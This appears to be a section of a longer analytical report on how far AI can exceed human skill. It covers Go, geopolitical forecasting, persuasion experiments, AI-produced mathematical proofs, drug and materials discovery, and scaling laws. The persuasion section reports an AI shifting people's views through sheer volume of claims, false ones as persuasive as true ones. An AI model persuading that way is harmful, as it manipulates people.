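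In Go, the gap between the best programs and the best humans looks enormous or modest depending on the measure. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. But as in chess, a fairly small material advantage can make up for a very large difference in skill. The weaker player in Go can start with a handicap of extra stones, and two or three seem to be enough to give the best humans a chance. In 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite receiving a two-stone handicap. In 2019 Lee Sedol won one two-stone game against the Korean program HanDol and lost another.

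Go programs are probably further from perfect play than chess engines are. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without any handicap. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones, and the program did not detect the danger in time. A perfect player would never lose this way, so a system can be far better than humans in ordinary play and still have a lot of room to improve.

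### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a poor guide to most real-world tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people are rarely so limited that AI can far outperform them. In many areas, they think, much of the error comes from randomness in the world, and people already perform near the limit. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

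Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better. (An older version doubles all these numbers. On that scale, Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 in the Good Judgment Project's first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants, and 0.07 by the end of the second.)

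In 2025 AI was still worse at forecasting than the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench, on which lower scores are better. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected AI to catch up in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

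The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people and AI more directly by giving both the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best AI bots scored against a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
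|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for the gap between the bots and the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots did worst. A year later the gap had almost disappeared. The best people may still have a small lead, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. But Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

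On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included how much crude oil would cost and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months.

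### Whether AI has matched superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Many of these questions are about one-off events, so they test judgement better than questions about economic statistics or share prices. The institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024, and that comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

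Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although teams usually do better, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The benchmark had shown GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

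Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested this suspicion more widely. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including AI systems and groups of people. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the prices they had seen, and none reliably did better after a correction for the large number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because repeating the market price would have done about as well.

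A result from the American elections in November, however, suggests that market prices are not yet near the ceiling. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races as they stood the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races are not much evidence, especially since a national swing affects all of them at once, and Good Judgment did the scoring itself. The comparison didn't include any AI.

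Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling. Its author, Robert de Neufville, works with Preseen, a company that builds such forecasters. He says the forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can read, and sometimes make probability errors that look fixable. He thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do, since they finish in half an hour what would take him a week.

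Some kinds of forecast remain largely untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, says that AI matches or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Researchers have also had little time to test AI on forecasts several years ahead, where many institutions need help.

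So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up on accuracy. AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them, and nobody has shown that it beats a good team. But AI was far behind in mid-2025, so matching trained people in 2026 does not show that it has reached a ceiling. If AI scores stay near human scores for several more years while the systems improve at other tasks, that would be good evidence that both are near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

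AI forecasting is already much faster and cheaper than human forecasting. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Someone who needs 1,000 forecasts within a week could therefore get much more from AI than from people, even if each AI forecast is no more accurate.

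### Persuasion

The evidence from persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the topics and got paid time to prepare, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

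The table gives the average rise in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

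For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect and found none who reliably beat the AI.

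The AI seems to have won because it could write so much. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than false ones.

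This helps explain why chaos in the brain may offer little protection against manipulation. The AI presented many arguments, could respond to each reply, and changed people's views on average, without having to foresee how any particular person would react. Changing views on average is much easier than keeping precise control of one person for years, which Heninger and Johnson's argument may still rule out.

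In a fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about the charity received a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

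Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction was that trained people are already near the limit, and for persuasion by text this now looks wrong. They could fairly answer that these experiments don't test the prediction itself, which was about getting people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is a small sacrifice that many people are happy to make. They could also point out that they allowed people simple automated tools, whereas the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A debater who could paste in prepared arguments might have closed some of the gap.

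It may still be right in other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken or face-to-face conversation, where writing quickly would help an AI less. They also didn't test persuaders whom people already knew and trusted, or groups such as experienced negotiators and politicians.

### Which ceilings are low

The ceiling is low when nobody can get the information needed for a better result. This is true of predicting the weather on a particular day next year, the thirtieth bounce of a pinball that nobody can steer, and probably the details of politics several decades from now. We can put an upper bound on how well any AI could make these predictions without knowing how it works, but the bound doesn't limit what an AI might achieve by other means.

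The ceiling is well above human performance when people have the information but can't process it fast enough. Chess positions contain everything a player needs to know, but most people can't look far enough ahead. The debaters had days to find facts about their topics but could type only a few in each message. The ceiling is probably also well above human performance for work that depends on reading, calculating or writing large amounts in a short time, even when each step is easy for a person.

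Forecasts of world events over the next few months are somewhere in between. Part of the error comes from facts nobody could know, and part from documents nobody had time to read. We don't know how large each part is. AI will reduce only the error from unread documents, so we should learn more about where the ceiling is from the scores of future systems.

Slightly better accuracy may bring large gains even if accuracy has a low ceiling. A gambler who wins 55% of bets at even odds, staking a tenth of their money each time, would typically have about 150 times their starting money after 1,000 bets. Someone who won 50% of the same bets would have lost almost everything. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though this was among the best returns in the market's history and so probably involved a lot of luck. Such gains also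 shrink as competitors get equally good forecasts. But in markets, elections and wars, an agent only has to do better than its rivals, so a small advantage in accuracy can be enough to win.

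## What AI systems have invented so far

To get near a ceiling far above human skill, an AI usually has to find methods that people have not found. The view that nobody can bound an inventive AI also depends on AI finding new methods, since it concerns agents that add to their own means. By December 2026, AI systems' record of invention was much stronger in mathematics than in laboratories and clinics.

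### AlphaEvolve's loop of proposals, scores and selection

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that invents algorithms, in May 2025. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
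4. The evaluator scores the changed program.
5. Programs that score well join the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

Most of the proposals are useless. This costs little, because the evaluator discards them without anyone having to read them.

The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that, applied twice, needs only 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, for which Strassen's record had stood for 56 years. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying it out.

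Readers soon pointed out that mathematicians already knew methods with 46 multiplications. Those methods assume that *ab* equals *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they don't work on the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method does, but its gain over Strassen's is small. For large *n* × *n* matrices, it takes about *n*^2.793 steps, compared with about *n*^2.807 for Strassen's.

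DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. Its other results were practical, including the improvements to chip circuits that Genewein and colleagues mention. One of these removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a planned Google chip. Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct, but their design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, which shows that an invention can be useful without being surprising.

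### Two of 68 open problems

Companies choose which successes to announce, and some early announcements were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had listed them as open because he did not know of those solutions.

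By August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, with proofs that the proof assistant Lean had checked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many problems Astra had failed to solve or the total cost of those failures. Without the number of failures, readers can't tell whether Astra succeeded in ten of twelve attempts or ten of ten thousand.

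Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that records failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for ones that seemed both important and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean without help. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models solved none.

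Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These do not count towards the score, but they raised the number of problems solved to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
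| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems every time Epoch asked, but it failed at least once on each of the other three. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, most of which was spent on failed attempts.

The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, with an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

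These results would soon have proved too low as a rough upper bound on what AI could do with such problems that autumn. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, including 12 that Astra had failed to solve in any of Epoch's attempts. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which had used a stronger model.

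### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had announced that model's first major result on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer to each.

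The model's answer is that a blowup can happen. In its proof, a smooth outside force, which Clay's rules allow, acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusual detail about how the system worked and what people did:

- On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions.
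- They asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.
- Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours, by finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
- Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
- They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the rest.

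The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. People chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and moved ideas between groups, while the agents worked out the mathematics.

The result surprised OpenAI, whose Noam Brown said of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Specialists were less surprised that someone had solved this one. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

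Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close, having used AI to prove related results. They built on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, to whom Buckmaster gives much of the credit in Smithsonian Magazine. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts that the pair kept in Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders can't check this, so it is hard to say how much of the idea came from the model itself.

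### What a proof checker can certify

Mathematicians who had looked at the proof by late September believed it was correct, but they had learned little from its 166 dense pages. Much of their confidence came from the proof having passed Lean's check. That check establishes only the exact statement written in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the right one.

The check also doesn't cover the written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to put a faulty proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A reader who saw only that the code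 had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a somewhat different argument from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

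The theorem is therefore probably true, but its written explanation still needs ordinary review. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Clay's rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't formally recognise any solution before late 2028. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup without outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

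### Hundreds of manuscripts and a 17-million-line proof

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, but a family can contain several results, so the true share could differ. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions, including a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which people edited for readability.

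OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's count in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he says some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about those that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

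The hardest problem that an AI has helped to solve is probably the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that, in effect, prime numbers stray as little as possible from their average spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an independent check in which two separately written checkers found no errors.

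Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he admits that his summary of its steps "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Nobody has fully explained the proof yet. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with help from several AI models, still relies on 13 assumptions it does not prove.

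AI has also supplied the labour to continue research programmes that people had abandoned. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use for subatomic forces, rests on sound mathematics. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code formulates the problem correctly. The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no comparable earlier work to build on, is "pretty far off".

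Witten's comment suggests a way to test whether these systems only finish what patient experts could have finished. If they do, their results should cluster around existing research programmes. The Yang–Mills proof fits this pattern, and the Navier–Stokes result fits it to some extent. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits it less well, because most experts had expected the hypothesis to be true.

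### Medicines, enzymes and materials

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, proposes hypotheses for biologists. Some of its agents write hypotheses and others criticise them. A language model then compares the hypotheses in a tournament, judging which of two is more promising, and the system refines the winners. AlphaEvolve's loop is similar, but it scores candidates by measurement instead of a model's judgment.

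In one project, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and specialists chose which ones to test. Google reported that several of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, including one with no earlier laboratory evidence to support it. The results are promising, but they don't show that the drugs would work as treatments, because many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

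The system did surprise at least one specialist. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, and its first suggestion matched what his laboratory had found but not published. However, an earlier paper from his group already contained much of the answer.

An announcement by Anthropic raises a similar question. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to the company, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, people had done much of the groundwork, so the discovery is weaker evidence that Claude could have begun one itself. Such disputes will probably become common, because scientists now give AI systems their unpublished work every day.

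AI-designed drugs are further along, partly because their designers started earlier. For idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a protein to target and a molecule to act on it. People then made and tested the molecule, now called rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on a placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial could easily show a smaller benefit or none.

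Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had gone further by the end of 2025, when the drug company Takeda reported success in phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company can ask regulators for approval. It is only partly an AI invention, although news reports often call it AI-designed. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind, along with machine learning and ordinary chemistry.

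The weakest case comes from materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. That year, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues analyzed its data and concluded that it had made no new materials. In their view, the software had analyzed X-ray measurements incorrectly, and many of the "new" compounds were known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted.

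The A-Lab's robots worked day and night, and a program quickly scored every result. But the scores were unreliable, so the laboratory could count a known material as a discovery.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

AI research may suit AI agents because most of its experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the work was unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original work judged the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

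Two cases are very few, and authors may be strict when judging someone else's answer to their own question. But the result casts doubt on the idea that AI can do any research that can be done entirely on a computer. Programs can check whether code runs and measure how accurate a model is, but none can yet reliably judge whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it.

### Whether fast scoring explains the successes

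These cases suggest that AI invents best where a program can score an attempt quickly and reliably. AlphaEvolve used automated evaluators, and the mathematicians used Lean to check proofs. The A-Lab scored its attempts quickly but unreliably, and testing a drug takes years.

Mathematics is a fairly good test of this explanation because Lean checks whether the steps of a proof follow, but not whether a reader can understand them. If fast scoring matters, AI should be much better at writing valid proofs than clear ones, and it is. One mathematician told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Another mathematician, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

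Three things count against making scoring the whole explanation.

The proof checker Lean could perfectly check proofs for all 68 of Epoch's problems, yet 51 were still unsolved at the end of October. This may be partly because Lean only accepts or rejects a complete proof and doesn't measure how close a failed approach came. AlphaEvolve's evaluators give a numerical score, which makes it much easier to improve a solution in small steps.

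The comparison between fields is also unfair to the laboratory sciences, because the mathematical results come from 2026 models while the drug and materials results come from systems several years older. A molecule that an AI designed in September 2026 could not have finished its trials by December, however good it was. Some of the gap between mathematics and medicine is therefore due to slow experiments, which delay human researchers too.

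Protein shapes are a different kind of exception. AI programs learned to predict them very well, even though each shape is a fact about the physical world, because biologists had spent decades measuring shapes and storing them in a public database. This gave the programs correct answers to learn from. So a field doesn't need instant experiments if people have already done enough experiments. Few fields have a collection that good, but a company could pay to create one.

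The explanation helps predict which inventions will come first, but it sets no upper bound, because people and AI systems can both build better scorers. A reliable simulation of human cells, for example, would give part of medicine a scorer closer to those mathematicians already have.

### Whether any invention has widened what AI can do next

The argument about upper bounds depends less on how many things AI systems have invented than on whether those inventions lead to more, as they would in an open-ended process. Animal traditions suggest that a long run of improvements can still stall.

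AlphaEvolve provides the clearest example of an AI invention that fed back into AI. It runs on Google's Gemini models, and it made one of the main calculations in their training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. By Amdahl's formula, that calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they make existing processes cheaper without letting them do anything new.

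The mathematical results come closer to widening what an AI can do. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem, and other agents then used that solution to work on Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Both are cases of technology generation, in which one discovery becomes a tool for the next. But both chains are short, and people directed at least the first. The new tools also help mainly with more mathematics. For instance, the faster algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis have no practical use so far.

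Longer chains will become cheaper to try. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, a run that costs $4 million today would cost about $1,000 in six years, and many more people could let agents build on one another's results for months instead of days. The agents could still run out of good ideas.

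People have also chosen most of the questions so far, and as long as they have to, their curiosity and budgets will limit what AI systems can discover. That may be starting to change. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated the questions itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

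## Predicting new capabilities from trends

OpenAI did not expect its model to solve any of the Millennium problems, although AI scores on mathematics tests had been rising for years. The four positions also disagree about whether people can predict the next capability. Testers who put an expiry date on a safety case have to estimate how fast models and tools will improve, usually from trends. People who think nobody can set an upper bound on what an inventive AI could do reply that trends in known tasks are of little use for predicting performance on unknown ones.

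### Scaling laws and a worked extrapolation

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its computing power, data or size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error of language models falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

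Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly.

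DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For Chinchilla, the last two terms are about 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger would take about 100 times as much computation. The two terms would shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss would fall to 1.81. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It would fall from 6.9 to 6.1.

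Such extrapolations can be accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, though simple laws sometimes break down. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track AI progress.

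But a fall in perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1 doesn't show what the larger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with a given skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If the model learns to multiply, and the probability it gives those answers rises from below 1% to 100%, its loss on them falls from about 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the curve.

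### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If many abilities appear this way, testing today's model gives little warning of what the next model will be able to do.

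Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure had created many of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became gradual.

Gradual gains in accuracy on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in ability when only completed tasks are counted. If a task needs 20 correct steps and each succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of completing it is *q*²⁰. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 completes the task about 1% of the time. This rises to about 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. Someone who records only completed tasks would therefore see a leap from 12% to 82% when per-step accuracy rose by nine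 percentage points.

This explains the jumps well, but it only partly solves the problem for forecasters. To use it in advance, they have to know which steps a task needs and be able to score them separately. The jump can also be what matters in practice, because a program that gets 19 of the 20 steps of a cyberattack right may achieve nothing. And the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even under measures that give partial credit.

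Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that performance on a particular task can be predicted, but not reliably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data and found a close linear relationship between loss and task performance, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

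Trends tend to predict performance better when the models are similar. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), earlier work shows that accuracy often follows simple formulas when researchers control the training, but frequently departs from them when developers train models in different ways. For example, *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions from computing power and the length of text given to the model, but the tests used variants of one older family, Llama 2.

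Forecasters can also predict scores without assuming a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on many models' past scores to predict how scores change. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Performance improved steadily with scale on some of these tasks and levelled off or got worse on others. The method works on tasks that were not in its training data, but it needs a model's earlier scores on the task, so someone must already have written the task and started testing models on it.

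### How METR measures time horizons

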